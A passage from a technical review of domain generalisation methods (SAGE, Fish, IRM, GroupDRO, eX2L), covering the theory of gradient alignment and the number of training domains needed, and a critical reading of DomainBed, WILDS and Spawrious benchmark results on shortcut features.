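which is −0.5 for three domains. This holds even if the gradients are tiny and the domains hardly disagree about where the minimum is. It may be part of the reason why similarity fell under ERM on VLCS as the loss went down, and a method can appear better aligned just because it is further from a minimum.

### Disagreement and flatness in the expected loss

The theorem behind SAGE describes more precisely how disagreement between domains affects the loss in a new one. Ballas and Diou treat the n source domains as independent random draws from a larger population of domains, and the new domain as another draw. Let θ* be the parameters with the lowest average loss over the whole population. Training finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on the n source domains, and small random noise then disturbs them. The expected extra loss, compared with θ*, is approximately

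(1/2n) · tr(H⁻¹Σ) + (σ²/2) · tr(H).

The symbols have these meanings:

- H is the Hessian, or curvature, of the average loss at θ*.
- Σ is the covariance matrix of the domain gradients at θ*, which describes how much they vary between domains.
- σ² is the variance of the noise added to each parameter.
- tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix.

The two terms are easy to derive with one parameter. Let h be the curvature and v the variance of the domain gradients. The average of n gradients at θ* has variance v/n and shifts the minimum away from θ* by a distance equal to its size divided by h, so the expected squared shift is v/(nh²). Moving a distance x from the minimum raises the loss by ½hx², so disagreement between domains raises the expected loss by v/(2nh). The noise has an expected square of σ², so it adds ½hσ². With v = 1, h = 2, σ = 0.1 and three source domains,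 disagreement adds 0.083 and noise adds 0.010. With thirty domains, disagreement adds 0.0083.

The curvature h divides the alignment term, v/h, and multiplies the other term. Ballas and Diou therefore describe a trade-off in which flattening the loss increases the penalty for disagreement. This is true only if the gradients stay the same. If a parameter's units are changed so that its curvature falls to a quarter, its gradients halve and their variance v also falls to a quarter, so v/h is unchanged. The loss can then become flatter without increasing the alignment term.

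The theorem offers less support for gradient alignment as a way to avoid shortcuts, because θ* is the ERM solution for an unlimited number of domains. If colour matched the label 85% of the time on average over the whole population, θ* would use colour, and perfect alignment would only bring the model closer to θ*. The support is weaker still for Colored MNIST, because its test domain is nothing like a random draw from the population that its source domains suggest. Ballas and Diou point out that the theorem applies only near one minimum and doesn't determine which minimum training reaches. The theorem also leaves out terms of order n^(−3/2), which could be substantial with three domains.

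To show that neither term limits the other, Ballas and Diou use quadratic losses with two parameters. One part of the loss sets the curvature, the same for every domain, and a separate part sets how the domains differ. Their construction can make the gap between the two terms as wide as one likes. One choice gives:

| Case | Curvature in each direction | Domain gradients at the minimum | tr(H) | tr(H⁻¹Σ) |
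|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat but misaligned | 0.005 | (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 0.01 | 200 |
| Aligned but sharp | 50 | (0.71, 0) and (−0.71, 0) | 100 | 0.01 |

A method that selected only for flat minima would accept the first case, and one that used only the alignment term would accept the second. The cosine similarity between the domain gradients is −1 in both cases, even though the second counts as aligned. SAGE sets its noise by cosine similarity, so it would add the maximum noise at both minima. The theorem's alignment term depends on the size of the disagreement relative to the curvature, and cosine similarity doesn't measure either quantity.

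Ballas and Diou also give an example with an invariant feature and a cue whose sign reverses between two domains. The invariant feature averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a variance of 9. The cue averages +2 and −2, with a variance of 0.01. A linear model trained on one domain alone by squared error puts a weight of about 0.0003 on the invariant feature and 0.499 or −0.499 on the cue, depending on the domain.

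When trained on both domains equally, plain ERM gives the invariant feature a weight of 0.1 and the cue a weight of zero, so the example doesn't show ERM failing when both domains are present. Its alignment term measures the risk of an unbalanced sample. If the training set is two random draws from these domains, half the time both draws are the same domain, and the model then relies on the cue. The exact expected extra loss from this is 0.27, while the theorem's approximation gives 0.20.

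The loss in this example also rises steeply when the invariant feature's weight changes, which is a warning about alignment without flatness. But the model's Hessian is the same at every parameter setting, so no flatter solution exists.

### How many domains are enough

More source domains make accidental agreement less likely, whether it comes from noise or from combinations of shortcuts. Suppose that colour matches the label 90% of the time in one source domain and 80% in the other, that a texture matches it 80% of the time in the first and 90% in the second, and that the two cues are independent among images with the same label. Neither cue is invariant, but the number of cues that indicate +1 passes the exact IRM test. In either domain, the label is +1 with probability 36/37 if both cues indicate +1, and with probability one half if they disagree. Predictions based on this count are 85%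 accurate on the source domains, but only 10% accurate in a new domain where each cue matches the label 10% of the time.

A third source domain where both cues match 90% of the time would expose this combination. In general, making the average pull of a weighted sum of k cues equal across n domains imposes n − 1 conditions on the k weights. If there are at least as many cues as domains, some useful combination will usually meet all the conditions. Three shortcuts that vary independently are therefore usually enough to form a combination with equal average pull in three source domains, and photographs probably contain more than three shortcuts.

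In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) study how many training domains a learner needs. They assume nothing about how the domains are related, only that some available model has an error a little below a threshold τ in every domain. The learner sees n randomly drawn domains and has to find a model whose error is at most τ in nearly all new ones.

Whether success on the training domains carries over to others depends on the domain shattering dimension, which is the size of the largest set of domains that the available models can shatter. They shatter a set if, for every way of dividing it into two groups, some model has an error clearly below a threshold τ on every domain in one group and above τ on every domain in the other. With three hospitals, there are eight such divisions. If the models can achieve all eight, success at two of the hospitals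 gives no assurance about the third.

For a dimension d, Dwork and colleagues prove that the model with the lowest worst-domain error on the source domains exceeds τ in at most a fraction of new domains of order

(d · log² n + log(1/δ))/n,

with probability at least 1 − δ. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general, apart from the squared logarithm. Their lower bound uses a slightly enlarged family of domains and a somewhat stricter error threshold. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a dimension of 3 and a failure rate of 10% call for about 30 domains. Three domains can't give a strong guarantee of this kind, unless the domains or the models are simple enough to make the dimension very small.

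Dwork and colleagues bound the domain shattering dimension using the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible way. The domain shattering dimension is at most of the order of the VC dimension times log(1/α), where α is the gap between the error threshold and the error that some available model achieves. Any class of models learnable within one domain is therefore also learnable across domains, given enough domains. For a large neural network this bound may be far too high to be useful, but the actual dimension can be much smaller. For example, it is 1 if all the domains are similar enough for every model.

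Their guarantee uses the worst source domain because a model can have a low average error and still fail in some domains. In their example, one model has an error of 0.3 in every domain, while another has no errors in half the domains and an error of 0.5 in the rest. ERM selects the second model because its average error is only 0.25, although it is no better than guessing in half the domains.

Collecting more domains makes ERM more likely to choose the uneven model. ERM chooses it 50% of the time with three random source domains, about 62% with ten, and about 97% with a hundred. Comparing the models on their worst source domain selects the uneven model only if every source domain comes from the half where it makes no errors, which has a probability of one in eight with three domains and about one in a thousand with ten. Whether ERM's choice is wrong depends on the goal, since the uneven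 model is more accurate on average.

GroupDRO uses the same worst-domain criterion, and models trained with it on Colored MNIST still rely on colour. This is consistent with the theorem, because the guarantee is for new domains drawn from the same population as the source domains. Two source domains in which colour is the better predictor of the label can't represent a population that includes domains where the correlation between colour and label is reversed.

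### When a single model can be best everywhere

In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) ask what any method would need to succeed. They define success strictly, as a model with the lowest possible loss in every domain, seen or unseen. They assume unlimited data from each source domain and treat every image as generated from causal features, which determine the label or its probability, and environmental features, such as the background.

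They also assume that images that look identical have the same label probabilities, even if different causal features produced them, and that every value of the causal features appears in at least one source domain. The second assumption is needed because a model can't learn about a species that no source camera has photographed.

Under these assumptions, a successful model must be optimal on every source domain. This alone isn't enough, because a model that uses background may also be optimal there. Vuong and colleagues prove that it becomes enough if any one of the following also holds:

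- the model's representation depends only on the causal features
- the source domains together contain every combination of causal and environmental features
- the model remains optimal under every change to the images that leaves the causal features alone

For cows and camels, the source domains would need to include both animals on grass, on sand and on every other background that might occur. Alternatively, researchers could alter the backgrounds, if they knew how to leave the animals unchanged. Vuong and colleagues argue that no one can verify these additional conditions with only a few domains. If cows always stand on grass and camels always on sand in the source data, for example, no test on that data can show whether a representation depends on the animal or on the ground.

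Vuong and colleagues also require the representation to keep all the information that an image contains about the causal features. Their assumptions allow a causal feature to appear in only one source domain, so invariant features don't always produce agreeing gradients. Suppose that bobcats live near only one of three cameras. A feature that responds only to bobcats then has zero gradient at the other two. A full sign mask blocks this feature along with one that responds to a smudge on that camera's lens, because the gradients alone don't distinguish the two.

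They argue that domain-alignment methods can lose necessary information in this way while trying to meet conditions that no one can verify. Ensembles, including weight-averaging methods such as SWAD, encourage a model to keep that information. They attribute SWAD's larger gains over ERM to this.

Requiring a model to be optimal on every source domain doesn't suit every problem, however. In their account of how images arise, the environmental features add no information about the label once the causal features are fixed. Colour in Colored MNIST does add information, because the dataset's designers chose it according to the label. When shape and colour both indicate +1, the correct probability of that label is 96% in one source domain and 92% in the other, so no single model is optimal in both. A model that uses only shape, which is what most methods are meant to find, isn't optimal in either.

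Raising the source loss can therefore be harmful or necessary, depending on the task. If an animal's shape determines its label, a model can ignore the background and still fit every source domain perfectly, so a penalty that leaves it with a higher loss has probably removed something useful. On Colored MNIST, the loss has to rise for the model to stop using colour. Researchers can't tell which kind of problem they have from agreement between the source domains.

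### What it costs to discard unstable features

Even a method that identifies every shortcut can lose accuracy by discarding them all. In Colored MNIST, if we knew how reliable colour was in the new domain, we could predict the label that colour indicates, the opposite label, or the label that shape indicates. If colour matches the label in a proportion c of images, the best possible accuracy is the largest of 75%, c and 1 − c. Using only shape loses no accuracy when c is between 25% and 75%, but it loses 15 percentage points when c is 10% or 90%, and 25 points when c is 0 or 100%.

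To recover this accuracy, the method in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* trains a separate colour predictor on the labels the shape predictor assigns to unlabelled images, then combines the two predictors. Training the combined predictor on those labels wouldn't work, because it could match every one by using shape alone and ignoring colour.

The paper proves that, with enough unlabelled data, the method can find the best combination if the stable (invariant) feature is informative about the label in the new domain and is independent of the unstable feature among images from that domain with the same label. The stable predictor need only be slightly better than chance, but a weak one requires much more data. With shape right 75% of the time, about 400 unlabelled images are enough to estimate colour's match rate to within 10 percentage points, but it would take about 10,000 if shape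 were right only 55% of the time.

If the features are not independent, the guesses can be misleading. Suppose colour makes exactly the same mistakes as the shape predictor. The two would agree on every image, and colour would look perfect despite being right only 75% of the time. Some useful features also can't be learned separately. If the label is 1 exactly when two coin flips differ, a predictor trained on only one of them does no better than chance.

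Strict domain generalisation doesn't allow unlabelled images from the new domain, so the model's use of colour has to be fixed without them, and ignoring colour may be the safest choice. But a penalty or mask that keeps colour out of the learned features also prevents anyone from using it later, when images from the new domain become available.

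## Whether the benchmarks contain the shortcuts that averaging keeps

On data with a deliberately added shortcut, methods that compare domains can beat ERM by tens of percentage points. With ten domains of coloured shapes, Fish classified every test image correctly while ERM did no better than guessing. On benchmarks of photographs and drawings, the lead is usually less than four points. These benchmarks may contain few shortcuts of the kind that averaging keeps. Alternatively, the shortcuts may be there, but the methods can't detect them, or researchers choose and score models in ways that hide the benefit.

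### DomainBed scores by network

The table below gives average accuracies (%) over five DomainBed datasets: PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and DomainNet. Most of the ResNet-50 scores come from a 2023 table by Wang and colleagues that is now mainly of historical interest. Those for SAM and GENIE come from Cho and colleagues. The CLIP scores come from Ballas and Diou's 2026 paper on SAGE, which fine-tunes CLIP's ViT-B/16 vision transformer.

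| Method | ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.3 | 75.5 |
| IRM | 61.6 | 75.6 |
| DANN | 62.6 | 75.1 |
| CORAL | 64.5 | 76.0 |
| Fish | 63.9 | 76.3 |
| Fishr | 64.0 | – |
| SAM | 64.1 | 76.2 |
| PGrad | 64.7 | – |
| PGrad-B | 65.3 | – |
| GENIE | 66.9 | – |
| Gradient-guided annealing | – | 77.1 |
| SAGE | – | 78.9 |

Ballas and Diou report an average of 75.0% for Fish with CLIP, which would put it below ERM, but its five scores average 76.3%. Switching ERM from ResNet-50 to CLIP adds 12.2 points, while the largest lead over ERM in either column is 3.6 points.

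The smaller leads depend on which ERM result a paper uses. In Shi and colleagues' table, Fish averages 63.9% on these five datasets and ERM averages 63.8%. Wang and colleagues give Fish the same 63.9% but put ERM at 63.3%, so Fish's lead grows from 0.1 to 0.6 points. The two tables seem to be copied from different editions of the DomainBed results. MMD's average is 63.6% in Shi and colleagues' table but 58.8% in Wang and colleagues', mostly because its DomainNet score drops from 39.4% to 23.4% (with an uncertainty of 9.5 points on the lower score).

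PGrad's 1.4-point lead comes from VLCS (+1.8), OfficeHome (+2.8) and TerraIncognita (+2.9). On PACS it scores 85.1%, below ERM's 85.5%, although Wang and colleagues write that it beats ERM on every dataset.

GENIE has the highest ResNet-50 score in the table. Cho and colleagues describe its lead over Adam, the usual optimiser for ERM, as 5.69%, a relative gain equal to 3.6 percentage points. TerraIncognita, where GENIE scores 52.0% and Adam 44.4%, accounts for 1.5 of those points. Cho and colleagues copied the Adam score from an earlier study, and their own runs of other optimisers sometimes gave very different results from the copied ones. Plain stochastic gradient descent reached 51.3% on OfficeHome after the usual 5,000 steps, whereas the copied figure is 68.5%. Its accuracy rose to 63.9% after 15,000 steps, so 5,000 were probably too few. SAM reached 70.0% on OfficeHome in the longer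 run, the same as GENIE's best. GENIE's overall average only equals that of SWAD, which doesn't compare domains.

SAGE leads ERM by 3.4 points, but Ballas and Diou took the scores of all earlier methods, including ERM, from the paper that introduced BOA. Better tuning might account for part of this lead, since Teterwak and colleagues' carefully tuned ERM reached 76.9% with a CLIP vision transformer. BOA, a regulariser that Ballas and Diou list with a network pretrained using SAM, scores 78.1%. That is 0.8 points below SAGE, or 0.2 points without DomainNet.

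SAGE's table has no error ranges, but Cho and colleagues' experiments with a single source domain give a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. With one domain, CORAL has nothing to align, so adding it to Adam left the scores on all four datasets unchanged. Adding it to GENIE changed them by 0.7 to 2.2 points, probably because of differences in tuning and random seeds. Training on one domain may be less stable than training on three, but a one-point lead on one dataset is still weak evidence.

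### Whether the gains come from comparing domains

Grouping batches at random reduced Fish to guessing on the coloured shapes. Shi and colleagues ran the same test on natural images, with these accuracies (%):

| Dataset | ERM | Fish, random groups | Fish, grouped by domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.5 | 77.7 | 77.6 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 83.9 | 85.5 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 66.5 | 68.6 |
| FMoW (land use in satellite images) | 31.7 | 33.4 | 34.3 |

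Grouping by domain adds 2.1 points on OfficeHome, 1.6 on PACS, 0.9 on FMoW and nothing on VLCS, compared with 50 on the coloured shapes. On PACS, this gain only offsets an apparent loss from the procedure itself. On FMoW, random groups give most of the gain over ERM, although their uncertainty is 1.7 points. The OfficeHome result is the best evidence that domain labels help, but the size of the gain is doubtful because the same paper's main table gives ERM 67.5% on OfficeHome. If these datasets contained a shortcut as strong as the colours, and Fish could detect it, grouping by domain should have helped much more.

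With a single source domain, GENIE outperforms Adam on average over four datasets (58.5% against 51.2%), as it did on PACS. With several source domains, adding CORAL's comparison between them lowered GENIE's average on the same datasets from 72.6% to 71.9%.

### Fish on WILDS

WILDS uses data from applications, so its shortcuts, if any, are ones that practitioners might meet. Shi and colleagues tested Fish on six of its datasets. They compared it with published ERM scores and with their own runs of ERM:

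| Dataset | Measure | ERM, published | ERM, their run | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PovertyMap (satellite images) | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Camelyon17 (tumour slides) | Average accuracy | 70.3 | 70.5 | 74.7 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Worst-region accuracy | 32.8 | 30.9 | 34.6 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | Worst-group accuracy | 56.0 | 58.1 | 72.8 |
| iWildCam (camera traps) | Macro F1 | 31.0 | 25.1 | 22.0 |
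| Amazon (product reviews) | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 53.8 | 53.3 | 53.3 |

The largest gain is on CivilComments, where Fish beats the published ERM score by 16.8 points. The test set's demographic groups also appear in training, so this dataset tests whether a model works for every known group rather than in a new domain. Methods designed to work for every known group achieve much of the same gain. Reweighting the groups gives 66.2% and GroupDRO gives 69.1%.

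The 4.4-point gain on Camelyon17 does concern new hospitals, but the scores vary a lot between runs. Shi and colleagues report Fish's uncertainty as 0.07 in a column of percentages. This is probably a fraction, meaning 7 points, since the other methods' uncertainties are between 6 and 12 points. If these are standard deviations over ten runs, Fish's lead over the published ERM score is only about 1.5 standard errors.

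On iWildCam, Fish scores 9.0 points below the published ERM result and 3.1 below Shi and colleagues' own ERM run. They write that Fish does about as well as the best method there, but CORAL scores 32.8 and Fish 22.0. The large number of cameras may have contributed to Fish's low score. This result matters because camera traps provide some of the best evidence of background shortcuts in natural data, so Fish might have been expected to help.

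PGrad-B slightly beat Fish on both satellite datasets, with an average regional accuracy of 52.1% against 51.8% on FMoW and a correlation of 0.82 against 0.80 on PovertyMap. Wang and colleagues don't include ERM in that comparison, so it doesn't show whether PGrad-B improves on averaging.

### Validation data that reward the shortcut

On Colored MNIST with training-domain validation, Fish scores 51.6%, no better than the nine methods in the original DomainBed study. Scores of about 52% look like guessing, but they are close to what one failure and two successes would produce. DomainBed holds out each of the three domains in turn:

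- When the test domain is the one where colour matches the label 10% of the time, colour is right 85% of the time in the source domains. A model that follows colour then scores 10%.
- When the test domain is the one where colour matches 90% of the time, the match rates in the source domains are 80% and 10%. They average 45%, so colour says little about the label, and the model with the lowest average loss follows shape and scores 75%.
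- When the test domain is the one where colour matches 80% of the time, the source rates average 50%, and the model again scores 75% by following shape.

The mean of these scores is 53.3%. Averaging keeps the shortcut only in the split with the 10% test domain, where training-domain validation would select a model that follows colour over any that had learned shape. Holding out a whole source domain for validation doesn't help, because colour is right at least 80% of the time in both source domains.

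Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, instead selected models on this dataset by the mean of average accuracy and worst-group accuracy, where a group is a combination of label and colour. A model that follows colour gets every image with a mismatched colour wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. On source data like those above, it would score (85 + 0)/2 = 42.5. A model that follows shape is right 75% of the time in every group and would score 75, so this rule would select it.

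With this rule, the methods no longer scored the same. ERM averaged 33.0% accuracy, while CORAL averaged 63.6%, IRM 65.1%, GroupDRO 66.1% and DANN 67.3%. GroupDRO here minimised the loss on the worst combination of label and colour rather than the worst domain. The selection rule needs a colour label for every validation image, which ordinary domain labels don't supply.

Sampling explains part of the difference between methods. Medina and colleagues drew ERM's training images at random, but for GroupDRO and their own method, eX2L, they drew equally from every combination of label and colour. Equal sampling makes colour useless for predicting the label, so ERM with the same sampling should also learn shape. In their preliminary tests, the worst-group validation accuracy of one version of eX2L was 66.4% with equal sampling and 5.4% with random sampling. eX2L's average accuracy of up to 69.7%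 on Colored MNIST is therefore weak evidence for the rest of the method.

Medina and colleagues' ERM baseline is also weak on Waterbirds, with a worst-group accuracy of 23.7% and a standard deviation of 21.1 points over three runs. Kirichenko and colleagues' ERM models reached about 75%. The two results aren't directly comparable because Medina and colleagues changed the mix of groups, but comparing the other methods with this baseline probably overstates their benefit.

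Poor model selection is a better explanation for the ties with ERM on Colored MNIST than for other methods' small leads over ERM on natural images. In the original DomainBed study, the best rival method beat ERM by an average of only half a point when models were chosen on the test domain itself, even with Colored MNIST included.

### What changes between domains

Zhu and colleagues attribute ERM's strong scores to benchmarks in which only the inputs change. They also calculate how much information about the domain can help a model when the correct labels change too. If the best classifiers with and without that information disagree on a share q of cases, the information lowers the error rate by at least qm and at most q, where m is the average gap in those cases between the probabilities of the two most likely labels, given the input and the domain information.

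In the example where two groups of readers usually label the same sentence in opposite ways, the two classifiers disagree in half the cases and the margin is 0.8. The reduction must therefore be between 40 and 50 percentage points, and it is 40.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on sentences that different people had rated for sentiment on a five-point scale, with about 40% disagreement. Pooled ERM and GroupDRO both reached 49.1% accuracy, CORAL 48.4% and IRM 48.1%. Adding each rater's demographic profile to the input raised ERM's accuracy to 90.5%. If the same people rated both training and test sentences, some of this gain could come from profiles detailed enough to identify individual raters. On Amazon reviews by people not in the training set, adding 20 of the reviewer's other reviews to the input raised average accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%.

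These results support the claim that the usual image benchmarks leave out an important kind of change, but they don't strengthen the case for suppressing shortcuts. IRM, CORAL and GroupDRO do no better than pooled ERM because they also give one answer per input and so are missing the same information.

### Accuracy that rises in both places

On many benchmarks, models with higher accuracy on the source domains also have higher accuracy on the unseen domain, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) ask whether such benchmarks are suitable for testing robustness to shortcuts, in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*

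In both Colored MNIST and Shi and colleagues' linear example, adopting the known shortcut raises source accuracy and lowers test accuracy. If a benchmark contained a shortcut like these, some models with lower source accuracy should do better in the new domain. If none do, giving up a shortcut may not improve test accuracy on that benchmark.

Models may use shortcuts even when their accuracies form a rising line. If every model relied on the background equally and lost 20 points at a new camera, their accuracies would still form a perfect line. In the early camera-trap experiment, cropping away most of the background raised accuracy at both seen and unseen locations. Cropping also makes the animal larger in the image, so removing the background doesn't account for the whole improvement. Still, a model can depend on the background in a way that hurts it everywhere, and a search for trade-offs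 between source and test accuracy would miss this.

### Whether pretraining has already covered the test domain

With CLIP, the test domain is less clearly new. DomainBed can hold out all the sketches in PACS during fine-tuning, but CLIP's pretraining images probably include many sketches. The benchmark may then test whether fine-tuning preserves the network's existing ability to recognise sketches, rather than whether a network trained on other styles can generalise to them.

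ERM's scores with the two networks fit this concern. The table compares Wang and colleagues' ResNet-50 results with Ballas and Diou's CLIP results:

| Dataset | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) | CLIP accuracy (%) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 | 95.9 | 72% |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 84.1 | 53% |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 59.5 | 31% |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 81.9 | 20% |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 56.1 | 19% |

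The share of errors removed is larger on the three datasets whose domains are styles than on the two that contain only photographs. This would be expected if CLIP's pretraining data included those styles. But CLIP also has a different architecture, and its training may be better suited to naming objects. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to remove particular styles from the pretraining data and train again.

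Accuracy on PACS is already so high that a better training rule could raise it only slightly. When Zhu and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on the features of a large, fixed CLIP network, pooled ERM scored 98.6%, the same as PromptStyler, an existing method that uses no images from the source domains. In SAGE's table, all the methods score between 95.8% and 97.4% on PACS, so the dataset can hardly show whether one of them avoids shortcuts better than another.

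### Wrong labels

In *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024), Qiao and Low describe ERM as learning a shortcut first and then memorising the exceptions. They predict that errors in the training labels make ERM rely more on shortcuts. On real datasets, however, methods that should resist this effect showed no clear gain over ERM.

Counting the examples that a network would have to memorise shows how noise could have this effect. Suppose the shape of an animal always gives its true class, the background matches that class in a proportion p of images, and a share η of the labels is wrong at random. A model that follows shape has to memorise a share η of the images. A model that follows the background has to memorise

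pη + (1 − p)(1 − η).

The difference between them, which is shape's advantage, is

(1 − p)(1 − 2η).

With p = 0.9 and no wrong labels, the background model has to memorise 10% of the images and the shape model none. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the background model has to memorise 30% and the shape model 25%, so shape's advantage halves from 10 percentage points to 5. If the background is much easier to learn, that advantage may be too small to make the network learn the shape.

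The effect may be hard to find in real data. By the same formula, if 5% of labels are wrong, shape's advantage falls only from 10 percentage points to 9. Colored MNIST is an extreme case, because a quarter of its labels are wrong and its designers matched the colours to the flipped labels. When people label photographs, their mistakes may have little to do with the background. If so, the background adds no information about the label beyond what the shape provides, and the best predictor ignores it whatever the error rate.

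### Spawrious and its controlled backgrounds

Spawrious tests more directly whether ERM's rivals do better when a benchmark contains realistic shortcuts. It consists of AI-generated images of dogs, and its designers control which breeds appear on which backgrounds. In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own main background during training, but some images of every breed have the same background, such as a beach. In the many-to-many version, each breed appears on two backgrounds. Both versions change the pairings at test time. The designers set the difficulty levels by how badly an ordinary ERM classifier does, which should favour ERM's rivals on the hard tasks.

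Medina and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 three times with each method. Average and worst-group accuracies (%) were:

| Method | One-to-one, easy: average | One-to-one, easy: worst group | Many-to-many, hard: average | Many-to-many, hard: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 91.0 | 84.1 | 77.4 | 54.9 |
| IRM | 93.0 | 86.2 | 64.7 | 35.2 |
| CORAL | 93.1 | 86.4 | 76.7 | 53.7 |
| DANN | 94.0 | 87.6 | 76.8 | 55.4 |
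| GroupDRO | 95.1 | 90.3 | 77.7 | 54.4 |
| eX2L | 94.3 | 88.1 | 82.2 | 66.3 |

These methods all beat ERM by two to four points on the easy task. On the hard task, CORAL, DANN and GroupDRO are within a point of ERM on average, and IRM is nearly 13 points behind. A lack of shortcuts therefore can't fully explain why ERM did as well as these methods on natural images, because they also fail to beat it on the hard task, despite the strong shortcut there.

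The common background may explain why the easy task is easier for them. When different breeds appear on the same beach, the background doesn't reveal the breed, and GroupDRO can give those images more weight. In the many-to-many task, combinations of backgrounds may instead predict the breed across the source domains. Suppose corgis appear on snow in one source domain and in a forest in another. "Snow or forest" would then predict the corgi in both, like "f2 or f3" in Shi and colleagues' linear example, and IRM would allow it. An AND-mask might block the separate cues for snow and forest, but Medina and colleagues didn't test gradient methods.

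eX2L does better on the hard task because, at least in part, it has more information. It trains one network to recognise the breed and another to recognise the background. For each network, a technique called Grad-CAM produces a heatmap of the image regions that contribute most to its prediction. A penalty on the similarity of the two heatmaps then discourages the breed network from relying on the background. This requires a background label for every training image.

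The size of eX2L's advantage is uncertain. Its average of 82.2% has a standard deviation of 3.9 points over the three runs, and it comes from the best of five measures of heatmap similarity. Cosine similarity gave 81.4%, but the other three gave between 60.8% and 76.1%, all below ERM.
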